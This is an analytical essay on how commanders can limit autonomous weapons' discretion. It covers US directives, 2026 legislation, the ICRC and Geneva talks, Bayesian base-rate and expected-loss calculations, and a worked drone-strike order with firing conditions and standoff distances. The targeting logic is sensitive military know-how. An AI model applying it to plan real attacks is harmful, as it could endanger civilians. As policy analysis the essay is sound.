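| Gun protecting a deployed uncrewed boat from drones, with an operator able to intervene | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel against objects |
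| Jammer that finds and disables drones by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Six drones hunting lorries on a public road | Yes | Autonomous attack, outside the exemptions for defence |

The exemption for ships and bases covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one at a time. It applies to "materiel targets", meaning objects, and only while an operator supervises the weapon. Human Rights Watch accepts that such an exception may be legitimate. An incoming missile carries no people and is hard to mistake for a civilian vehicle.

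The commander of the road mission doesn't apply for the senior approval herself, but it limits what she may delegate. The U.S. Department of Defense requires its combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training and approval. Suppose officials approved the drones for attacking tanks in a desert. Modifying them to hunt lorries on a road used by buses would change both the target set and the environment, and a substantial change in either calls for a new review, which her order can't replace, however well written it is.

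Senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Waivers exist because troops facing a new kind of enemy drone may die while a review is under way. But in wartime almost every promising weapon meets an urgent need, and a waiver removes the occasion for a senior official to ask about the buses. It does not change the commander's own duties under the law of war.

Little public evidence shows how the Pentagon has used these rules. A spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. That may be because the Pentagon had developed nothing outside the exemptions, or because it interpreted them broadly. Human Rights Watch recorded that an official at the 2023 briefing would not comment on whether any weapon had gone through the review by then.

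In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of how the Pentagon follows its AI guidance. The auditors surveyed ten officials from ten projects, out of more than 300, about six non-binding tenets in a 2021 memo, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, so a commander with a question might wait some time for an answer.

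### What changed in Washington in 2026

The presidential order of 5 June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. By early December there was no public report of a new version. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. An American commander would have to ask her legal adviser which text is in force.

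In the order, the White House asked for an update that would ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also called for all AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". This gave new prominence to an idea the Pentagon had played down in 2023, when it deleted several references to control from the directive. An update that applied the definition strictly could confine missions like the road mission to periods when the link works, because nobody can monitor or correct the drones during jamming. Under a looser reading, people could meet the requirement by programming limits beforehand.

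The order also replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from critical steps in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on autonomous nuclear launch decisions in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, along with a broader set of rules for autonomous weapons.

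The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as an attempt to specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Weapons would have to allow operator supervision, provide ways to intervene or end an action, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to supply monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The committee would turn the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work against realistic enemies, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

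These rules would answer part of Human Rights Watch's criticism, but they don't settle the commander's hardest case, in which a drone has every control on the list but none can reach it because the enemy has jammed the link. Whether the bill would allow the road mission depends on whether it requires only that a weapon can be supervised or that it is supervised when it fires.

The rules had not become law by mid-November. A motion to begin Senate debate on the bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its own defence bill eight days later, and staff from the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that both bills would expire if Congress did not finish work on them by 3 January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Senator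 Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text that the autonomous-weapons rules largely draw on, is in line to chair the Senate committee. He could reintroduce the rules even if the current bills expire.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been trying to field such weapons faster. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, but suggests that the office preparing it may influence funding recommendations, testing priorities and purchasing reform for the next few years. A memo of 30 November confirmed that the command should start work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the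 authorities he already has if Congress doesn't legislate.

In a memo two days before his September order, Hegseth also shortened approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists a ten-day target for legal reviews and an instruction to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. The memo left the rules on operational use unchanged. Faster approval can save lives if a tested weapon is sitting unused, but it gives lawyers less time to assess how the weapon affects civilians.

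The new targeting doctrine acknowledges the gap in guidance more openly than the public statements do. It suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and also that relying on AI raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines". NDTV reported that the doctrine doesn't provide those guidelines.

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic have fought over whether a supplier may set its own limits on military use. Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and it sued. A federal judge in California ruled in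 August that the blacklisting was illegal, though an appeals court in Washington had refused in April to lift a separate designation. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using the company's products. The June order directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policy, but allows temporary waivers. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many see this directive as a response to the dispute.

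### Britain, the Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 position requires human involvement "appropriate" to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it through live supervision or by setting a system's operating limits beforehand. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for those who develop and use such systems, and requires named senior officers to take responsibility. A British commander could defend the road mission by pointing to its limits on area, time and target profile, but she would still have to show that these were enough for a road that buses use.

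The ICRC wants stricter rules, in a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In its 2021 position, it suggested limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the area, duration and scale of use. It also suggested using these weapons only where there are no civilians, and ensuring that a person can supervise them and step in. The ban probably wouldn't cover the road mission, because the drones attack vehicles, even though the vehicles have drivers. The mission has tight limits on time and area, but a treaty with all of those restrictions would still forbid it as planned, because civilians use the road and nobody can step in during the jamming.

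The strongest argument for such lines is that a commander can check them before launch, whereas under a standard like "appropriate" she has to argue afterwards that she complied. The argument against them is that they may forbid useful attacks when the alternative is worse, such as shelling the road with unguided artillery. Advocates of flexible rules have to show in each case that the drones would harm fewer people than the shells, and they sometimes assume it instead.

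States took up the question in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, had asked whether the conference would be another missed opportunity. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the group may also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether to make it a binding protocol.

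The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a mandate however many others support it.

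The United States had opposed new treaty law for years before the conference. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that it preferred voluntary commitments and had proposed a code of conduct in 2021, which won little support. American officials have argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that autonomy can reduce civilian harm by making attacks more precise. Both points may be true, but knowing that existing law applies does not help a commander decide how long her judgement before launch stays valid.

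Earlier drafts from the expert group called for human judgement and control suited to the context, combining "judgement", the word the Americans prefer, with "control", the word their critics prefer. Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol, states will have to adopt and ratify it. If the group takes its full two years, new treaty obligations on autonomous weapons are unlikely to bind any commander before 2029.

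## Choosing how much discretion a mission needs

Debates about autonomous weapons usually put discretion on a single scale. With a person "in the loop", the weapon attacks only after someone approves. With a person "on the loop", it attacks unless someone stops it, and with a person "out of the loop", nobody approves or stops the attack. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on the war in Ukraine, starts from this scale and finds that practice at the front is more of a continuum. The scale is also too coarse for a commander. A drone that may choose which lorry to attack and fire once counts as "out of the loop", but so does one that may choose and keep firing, which is far more dangerous.

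### Six permissions

The commander can instead split the grant into six permissions and decide on each one by itself.

| Permission | Warship's gun during a missile attack | Road mission while the link works |
|---|---|---|
| Where to attack | Anywhere within range of the ship | Inside the area of 4 km by 6 km |
| When to attack | As long as the operator leaves automatic mode on | Within the 40 minutes |
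| What class of target | Fast objects closing on the ship | Enemy military lorries |
| Which individual target | Granted | Withheld: the operator picks from what the drones find |
| How many shots | Until the ammunition runs out | Eight, divided among the six drones |
| Whether to attack again | Granted | Withheld: the operator looks first |

Only the permission to choose the individual target changes the weapon's label under the Pentagon's directive, but the other five permissions can still affect who gets hurt. In 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drones' maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The people who sent the drones chose where to attack and apparently little else. Giving drones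 that much discretion may be tolerable in a field that holds only enemy soldiers, but in a village it would lead to a massacre.

A weapon can also be dangerous when its commander doesn't let it choose the target. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, gave Schneider an example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires a homing missile at an enemy radar, and the missile destroys the radar its seeker detects, even if that radar is on the roof of a school.

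The permissions also interact. Suppose the commander allows eight shots in total, and the jamming stops the drones from communicating with each other as well as with the operator. No drone can then track how many shots the others have fired, so she has to divide the eight shots before launch, for instance by giving two drones two shots each and the other four one each. This ensures that the drones never exceed the total, but if the two drones with a spare shot see no lorries, she will get fewer strikes than she allowed.

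### What bears on each permission

The state of the link matters most on the road mission. While the link works, the weapon can request a permission the commander has withheld, which takes a little of the operator's time. Once the link fails, every withheld permission becomes a prohibition because there is nobody to ask. The commander therefore needs two settings for each permission, one for a working link and one for a lost link.

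Some research supports changing the settings during a mission. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, modelled AI agents in general, assuming that errors come in clusters and that checking for them uses resources. In their synthetic experiments, a policy that learned when to switch between autonomous and human-directed operation did better than staying in either mode throughout. For the drones, this is an argument for withdrawing permission to choose targets after one doubtful strike. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulated one-hour session for planning how to shut down an air-defence network without explosives, at the risk of cutting off civilians' fibre connections. The simulation reduced the AI's authority as uncertainty and workload rose. Its builders count this as a success because it matches military doctrine,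 but the simulation behaving as they wanted is little evidence that withdrawing authority saves lives.

The class of target the commander permits depends partly on whether the targets are people or objects. A soldier can surrender with a gesture that a sensor may miss, and Human Rights Watch doubts that machines could ever read such subtle cues or talk a person out of a confrontation. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly repeated their appeal to outlaw autonomous weapons aimed at people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026). On 3 December, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific prohibition. The commander can forbid the weapon to target people at all, as she has on the road mission. But nearly every lorry has a driver, so this protects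 people who climb out better than those still inside.

Nearby civilians and friendly forces affect where and when the drones may attack. A patrol east of the area is a reason to move the eastern edge inwards, and a weekly market is a reason to choose another day. The consequences of a wrong shot and of a missed one affect nearly everything else, including how often the drones may fire and how confident the classifier must be.

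### A time budget

Speed is the usual reason for giving a weapon discretion, and a commander can calculate whether it applies to her mission. Suppose a warship's radar detects four missiles 12 km away, all approaching at 300 m/s. They will arrive in 12,000 / 300 = 40 seconds. The radar needs 10 seconds to establish their tracks, and an interceptor takes 12 seconds to reach its target, which leaves 40 − 10 − 12 = 18 seconds for deciding. An operator who needs 8 seconds to confirm each missile can confirm only two in that time. She would confirm the third 34 seconds after detection, and its interceptor would arrive 6 seconds too late.

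In general, the number of targets an operator can confirm is

n = (d / v − t₁ − t₂) / t₃, rounded down,

where d is the distance at detection, v the missiles' speed, t₁ the tracking time, t₂ the interceptor's flight time and t₃ the time for one confirmation.

Small changes in missile speed matter a good deal. At 400 m/s the missiles arrive in 30 seconds, and the operator can clear only one. At 600 m/s they arrive in 20 seconds. Tracking and interception together take longer than that, so even a fully automatic gun would fail.

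The result for the 300 m/s missiles doesn't prove that the gun must choose its own targets. A second operator could clear the other two missiles, or a radar that detected them at 16.2 km would give one operator time to clear all four. She could also approve the whole salvo in one 8-second decision, since the directive lets an operator select a specific group of targets. Horowitz describes a broader kind of approval, in which an operator of the Phalanx, the US Navy's rapid-firing defensive gun, can switch on its algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. She decides when the gun may act, and the gun chooses each missile. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, lists other systems that can work this way under defined conditions, including the Patriot air-defence system and the Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area until it finds a target.

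An 8-second confirmation may also be of very little use. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* disputes the common belief that higher stakes always call for a person in the loop, arguing that human oversight corrects errors less well in a crisis because people have to act quickly on incomplete information. This is plausible, but it is also partly a reason to give the operator more time when the commander can.

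On the road mission, the commander has time to confirm each target while the link works. A lorry takes nine minutes to cross the area, and a drone can keep circling above it. Even if each confirmation takes 30 seconds, eight of them take four minutes out of the 40. Her only reason to let the drones choose their own lorries is the jamming.

### Why the same weapon needs different discretion in different skies

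How far a commander can rely on a classifier depends on how common hostile tracks are. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks as hostile (its hit rate) and also flags 1% of harmless tracks (its false-alarm rate), and one track in 1,000 is hostile. Of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and it flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless tracks, which is 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks, or about 9%, are hostile.

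If half the tracks are hostile, the classifier flags 49,500 hostile tracks and 500 harmless ones, and 99% of its flags are correct. The software has not improved at all. The share of hostile tracks in the sky, called the base rate, has changed. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

p = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

Here p is the probability that a flagged track is hostile, h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate.

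The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides a real base rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied how the Patriot system performed there. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties around them. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 410 of those flights. Even if it had also flagged all nine missiles, they would have made up only about 2% of its flags. The batteries did far better, firing on coalition aircraft in two incidents, or about once in 20,000 flights. But two mistakes is still a high proportion next to nine engagements of real missiles. According to the board, the largely automatic way of operating would have suited heavy missile attacks, but it was poorly suited to a sky with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended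 more oversight and control by operators.

*How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, an opinion column in The Blaze, applies similar reasoning to the weapons control orders. It argues that an autonomous weapon hunting warships in the Taiwan Strait could operate under weapons tight or even weapons free, while the same weapon in central Tehran should be under weapons hold, with a person authorising each attack. The principle is sound, but the example assumes that civilian shipping has left the strait. Merchant ships ordinarily use the strait in large numbers, so a commander would need to verify that assumption before relying on it.

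A minimum accuracy is also a poor test on its own, because the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a synthetic case in which an autonomous weapon may be used only if its classifier is at least 88% accurate. Suppose the road mission's drones just pass this test, with a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. On an ordinary day, 30 vehicles use the road in the 40 minutes, and ten of them are military. On average the software flags 8.8 military vehicles and 2.4 civilian ones, so 79% of its flags are correct. On market day there are 300 vehicles, of which ten are still military. The software then flags an average of 8.8 military vehicles and 34.8 civilian ones, so only 20% of its flags are correct. Software that labelled every vehicle civilian would be 97% accurate on market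 day but would find no military vehicles.

The base rate can also fall during the mission. After the first strikes, the enemy may turn its lorries round while farmers who haven't heard the news drive on. If only one military vehicle then enters along with 20 civilian ones, 27% of the flags will be correct. This is a good reason to give the drones a short time window, or to end permission to attack after the first few strikes.

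### Expected loss with and without confirmation

The time budget favours letting the weapon fire without asking, and a low base rate favours asking first. To weigh one against the other, a commander can estimate the average harm under each policy. Let W be the harm from firing at the wrong target and M the harm from letting a real one go. If the weapon fires at every flag, and every shot hits, the expected loss per flag is

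(1 − p)·W.

If it fires only after a person confirms, the expected loss per flag is

t·[(1 − p)(1 − c)·W + p·r·M] + (1 − t)·p·M,

where t is the share of flags the operator reaches in time, c the share of false alarms she catches, and r the share of real targets she wrongly rejects. The last term covers the flags she never reaches, at which the weapon holds fire.

Suppose she catches 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of real targets. Count a wrong shot and a missed missile as one unit of harm each. In the heavy attack, half of all tracks are hostile and she has time to check half the flags, as in the time budget. In the quiet sky, one track in 1,000 is hostile and she has time to check every flag.

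| Policy | Loss per 100 flags, heavy attack | Loss per 100 flags, quiet sky |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at every flag | 1 | 91 |
| Fire only after confirmation | 52 | 9.5 |
| Never fire | 99 | 9 |

In the heavy attack, requiring confirmation raises the loss from 1 to 52, nearly all of it from missiles that nobody had time to check. In the quiet sky, it cuts the loss from 91 to 9.5, but never firing does slightly better because more than half of the confirmed targets are harmless. If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a wrong shot, the loss in the quiet sky is about 14 with confirmation and about 90 if the weapon either fires without confirmation or never fires. Requiring confirmation in a quiet sky therefore makes sense only if missiles are dangerous enough to be worth shooting at.

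Much also depends on what the gun does when the operator doesn't respond. If the gun in the heavy attack fires at any target the operator hasn't reached, instead of holding fire, the loss with confirmation falls from 52 to 3. Letting the operator veto shots adds a little protection with a modest downside, whereas requiring the operator's approval may lose the ship.

The operator's error rates are the least reliable numbers in the table. If she approves everything the software proposes, c is zero, and the loss with confirmation in the quiet sky goes back to 91. Patriot crews' training encouraged them to trust the software. Workload also changes the rates. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured volunteers' hit and false-alarm rates on a simulated radar display at four levels of workload, and used the results to decide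 which cases software should refer to a person. A commander could similarly send her operator only the doubtful tracks, which leaves more time for each.

On the road mission after the jamming starts, the operator reaches no flags at all, so t is zero. The choice is then between firing and holding fire, and firing has the lower expected loss only if

p > W / (W + M).

If hitting a civilian vehicle is ten times as bad as letting a military lorry pass, p must exceed 10/11, or 91%. It is only 20% on market day and 79% on an ordinary day. The commander can raise p by requiring a second sign that a vehicle is military, such as its place in a column. If the second sign is as reliable as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, p rises to 96% on an ordinary day, though the drones will attack about eight of the ten military lorries instead of nine. On market day p rises only to 65%.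 With these numbers, she should let the drones choose lorries during the jamming on an ordinary day, with both signs required, but not on market day.

### What the calculation leaves out

The error rates are the first thing to doubt, because they come from tests and the enemy may not behave as the test vehicles did. ARI proposes certifying weapons before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system can be trusted and under what conditions it is most likely to fail. This would help if the results included a separate error rate for each setting, because the commander could learn little about her road from an average for all roads. The drones also share their software, so one unfamiliar type of vehicle may cause six wrong strikes in an afternoon when she would expect one from the average rate.

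The law limits how far a commander may trade wrong shots against missed ones. The commander may not attack a vehicle that is probably civilian, however large M is. Escalation is also hard to express as a number. Shooting down a neutral country's aircraft might kill two people and bring that country into the war, and a single value for W doesn't separate the likely harm from the worst case. Someone also has to choose W and M, and the people aboard the warship may choose different values from the people aboard an airliner.

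People disagree more fundamentally about whether outcomes are the right thing to count. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, urged governments in the Geneva talks to focus on reducing inadvertent engagements rather than on processes such as human control. That view supports calculating expected loss, and it has considerable merit, because people killed by mistake are no better off if a human made the decision. But Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that systematic killing by autonomous weapons dehumanises both the people it targets and the people who carry it out, and that routine and official authorisation make this worse. If they are right, a policy with fewer wrong deaths could still be wrong. It could even increase deaths in the long run, if commanders who no longer look at targets become readier to order attacks. The formula would leave out the deaths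 from those additional attacks, because it counts only the mistakes in attacks that someone has already decided to permit.

The danger to the people kept involved is missing too. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukraine's defence minister wants to remove operators from the battlefield. For now, he aims to let them control drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them while keeping human confirmation, as long as the communication links hold.

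### Command by intent or a judgement on each target

Hepworth and colleagues would give machines more discretion by extending mission command to them. They want "meaningful human command" to replace meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene. Devitt (2023) had introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" for a narrower idea, in which people write directives in advance that limit what a weapon may do, much as patients write instructions about their future care.

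Supporters of greater discretion argue that a weapon that needs constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can attack, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They also deny that delegating to a machine leaves a gap in accountability, because armies already assign responsibility through command rather than through control of every act.

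As part of their case, they reassess which principles of mission command suit machines. R. J. Bunker graded these principles in 2020, and the cautious "Yes and No" verdicts are his.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Yes and No | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and No | Yes, in the sense of a working model of the mission |
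| Disciplined initiative | Yes and No | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mission orders | Yes and No | Yes |

Mutual trust stays at "No" because the machine can't trust its commander, even though she can have confidence in it. The evidence for the four upgraded grades is thin, consisting largely of a fictional story about a ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

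The vehicle exceeded its limit by just over a minute on an hour-long journey, and the likely alternative was a soldier dying beside a fallen tree. Most people would want it to go on, but the story is a poor guide to weapons because a mistake by the vehicle would have wasted only a little time. The paper also concedes that nobody has yet measured or even defined a machine's understanding of a mission, which makes the "Yes" for shared understanding look premature.

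Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, wants a person to make the lethal decision in close ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he bases this on his worst mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers, both of whom survived.

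The story is a surprising one to use in support of human judgement, since the human in it judged wrongly. Ramos accepts that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he objects to letting it decide. A child crouching on a ruined street may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks that telling these apart requires reading intent and social cues, which software that matches pixels to learned patterns cannot do. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

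Three reports could mislead him if they shared a cause of error. In an invented example, the odds beforehand are one to nine that the movement is the enemy's, and each report is nine times as likely if it is. By Bayes' rule, one report makes the odds even, and three independent reports raise them to 81 to 1. But if the snipers and the machine-gunners were looking at the same figures through the same smoke, their agreement added much less than it seemed to. A machine that combines several sensors has the same weakness when the sensors share a cause of error, which is why the second sign on the road mission has to be independent of the first.

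The short time available supports Hepworth and colleagues against anyone who would require confirmation for each missile, but Ramos already exempts most such cases from his rule. A ship's gun needs a narrow class of targets and an operator who can switch it on, and the time pressure doesn't show that it also needs to interpret a commander's intent. In close combat, a soldier may have only a second or two, and software that waited for his approval, as Ramos's rule requires, might be too slow to save him.

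The low base rate of fighters supports Ramos in the street case. Fighters there are few among many civilians and try to look like them, so even a good classifier would produce mostly false alarms. Ramos regards the gap as structural, but this argument concerns error rates, not whether software can judge. If tests on real streets someday showed that software made far fewer mistakes than tired soldiers, the calculation would favour the software. Ramos could then argue from responsibility instead. He told his commander immediately that the decision had been his, and no classifier can take responsibility in that way. Hepworth and colleagues would answer that the person who sent the classifier can take responsibility for the decision.

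Their approach suits a weapon least when the link goes down. In their story, a vehicle that loses contact gets more freedom, as a good lieutenant would. But a weapon that loses contact loses the only person who could catch its false alarms. Unless nearly everything in the area is a legitimate target, the commander should narrow the weapon's permissions when contact is lost. On the road mission, she does this by requiring the second sign.

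## Writing the orders so that a machine can be held to them

Once the commander has decided what to permit, she has to write it down so that software can check each shot beforehand and an inquiry can check it afterwards. In a 2007 request for proposals, quoted in lecture slides from Tufts University, the US Army asked bidders to consider fully autonomous engagement "under user-defined conditions", but defining those conditions is the difficult part.

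Some software already lets commanders enter their guidance in a form. According to the U.S. Army's *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats*, a platoon leader used a planning tool to enter target range, areas of engagement, types of high-payoff target, probability of a kill and ammunition expenditure. Each of these is a place, a category or a number, so a program can compare it with a reading.

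### Six conditions that must all hold

The core of a grant is a list of conditions, and the weapon may fire only while every one of them is true:

x ∈ A, t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁, m ≥ θ, d ≥ r, n ≥ 1, s = 0

Here x is the target's position and A is the permitted area. The time of impact, t, must fall between t₀ and t₁. The match between the target and the profile, m, must reach the threshold θ. The distance from the target to the nearest protected object, such as a bus or an ambulance, is d, and r is the shortest distance the commander will accept. The drone has n shots left, and s changes from 0 to 1 when an order to stop arrives.

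If any one of the six conditions fails, the shot is outside the grant, even if the other five hold. A perfect match can't make up for a lorry being 10 m beyond the edge. Under a scoring system, by contrast, a drone could cross the northern edge and still come out eight points ahead.

The distance r has to allow for movement while the missile is in the air. Suppose the missile flies for five seconds, the lorry is doing 40 km/h (11 m/s) and a bus is coming towards it at 54 km/h (15 m/s). The gap between them shrinks by 26 × 5 = 130 m before impact. If the blast endangers people within 50 m and the drone's measurements may be off by 20 m, r must be 130 + 50 + 20 = 200 m. If the order used the blast radius alone, the drone could fire when the bus was 130 m from the lorry, and the two would meet just as the missile landed.

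The order also needs a rule for missing readings. If trees hide part of the verge, the drone may detect no bus within 200 m even though one is there. The order should therefore count a condition as true only when a reading supports it, which here requires the drone's camera to see the whole circle.

The match threshold is the condition most likely to mislead the commander. Devitt, the philosopher who introduced "meaningful human command", points out that when software is 95% confident it has found an enemy truck, the figure measures how well the image fits the software's model of a truck. The image may show only cardboard cut-outs of wheels, and in fog the software may take every vehicle for a truck. A threshold is meaningful only in conditions like those it was tested in, so the order should also limit the light and weather in which the weapon may attack.

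An order that specifies a place but no other conditions leaves everything there open to attack, which can be deadly. In July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that its operators had sent it to the general area and that it then picked its own target, most likely propane tanks.

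Adding conditions also reduces the number of military lorries that the drone may attack. Of the ten on an ordinary day, about eight show both signs that the commander requires after the link fails. If the surroundings are clear and visible half the time, only about four of the ten qualify at any given moment. A drone can wait for a better moment, but some lorries will get through.

### The order for the road mission

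The commander's order opens with a sentence for her staff and the operator: "Delay ammunition on its way to the enemy's guns this afternoon, without harming civilians who use the road." The drones can't use that sentence, so they get the following lines instead. These are valid for one Tuesday, which isn't a market day.

| Line | While the link works | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Area | The box of 4 km by 6 km, less a margin of 50 m inside each edge and 300 m inside the eastern one | The same, but each armed drone keeps to its own 1.5 km of road |
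| 2. Time | Impact between 14:00 and 14:40 | Until 14:40, or 15 minutes after losing contact if that is sooner |
| 3. Target | Military lorry heading for the front, match of 0.90 or more, no medical marking | The same, and part of a column of three or more |
| 4. Choice of target | Operator | Drone |
| 5. Protected objects | No civilian vehicle, ambulance, person on foot or inhabited building within 200 m, and the whole circle in view | The same |
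| 6. Shots | Four, which the operator releases one at a time | One each for drones 1 to 4, none for drones 5 and 6 |
| 7. Stationary or damaged vehicles | Only after the operator has looked again | Never |
| 8. Weather | Daylight without fog | The same |
| 9. Order to stop | Ends all permission to fire | An order received earlier still holds |

Five general rules follow:

1. A drone treats the link as lost after ten seconds without an authenticated message. Drones 5 and 6 then fly home. If contact returns, the rules for a working link apply again.
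2. All conditions must hold for three seconds without a break before a drone fires.
3. If a reading is missing or two lines conflict, the drone holds fire and records the reason.
4. The operator may narrow any line by radio. Only a new order from the commander, loaded before launch, can widen one.
5. All permission to fire ends at 14:40. The drones then fly home with their unused missiles, and nobody can extend the time by radio.

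The 15 minutes in line 2 reflect how quickly the commander's knowledge of the road goes out of date. Under line 4, the enemy can make the drones choose the targets by jamming the link, so lines 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 become stricter at the same moment. Under rule 4, an enemy who broke into the link could stop the drones or misuse them inside the box, but couldn't send them to attack a village outside it.

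Rule 3 settles cases that nobody foresaw. If a column of lorries halts at a level crossing, line 3 permits an attack and line 7 forbids it, so the drones wait. Holding fire is a sensible default against lorries because they will move again. On a warship under attack, the commander might instead make firing the default against missiles that the gun is already tracking.

The order must also state how an inquiry will interpret line 5, which combines facts, such as position and time, with the drone's own assessments, such as the match. If the software fails to recognise a bus, that is a mistake within the discretion granted, like attacking the removal van. But it is a breach if the software recognises the bus, misjudges the distance and fires when the bus is 150 m away.

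### Words that resist measurement

Limits on area, time and number convert well into orders a machine can follow because a sensor or counter can measure them directly. Rules of engagement also contain terms that describe what a person is thinking or require someone to weigh one value against another. For example, "hostile intent" means that someone is about to attack, and it often allows soldiers to fire first. A van speeding towards a checkpoint may be carrying a bomb or a woman in labour, and a sensor can't tell which from its speed.

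The commander can leave such a word to a person, replace it with a stricter rule that a sensor can check, or bar the mission.

| Term | Leave it to a person | Replace it with a stricter rule | Bar the mission if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | The operator judges whether the van is a threat | Attack only vehicles that match a military profile | Only behaviour separates fighters from civilians |
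| Proportionate | The commander weighs each strike | No strike with a civilian within 200 m | Every worthwhile target is among civilians |
| Surrendering | The operator looks before each attack | Never attack people on foot or stationary vehicles | The enemy fights on foot and may give up |

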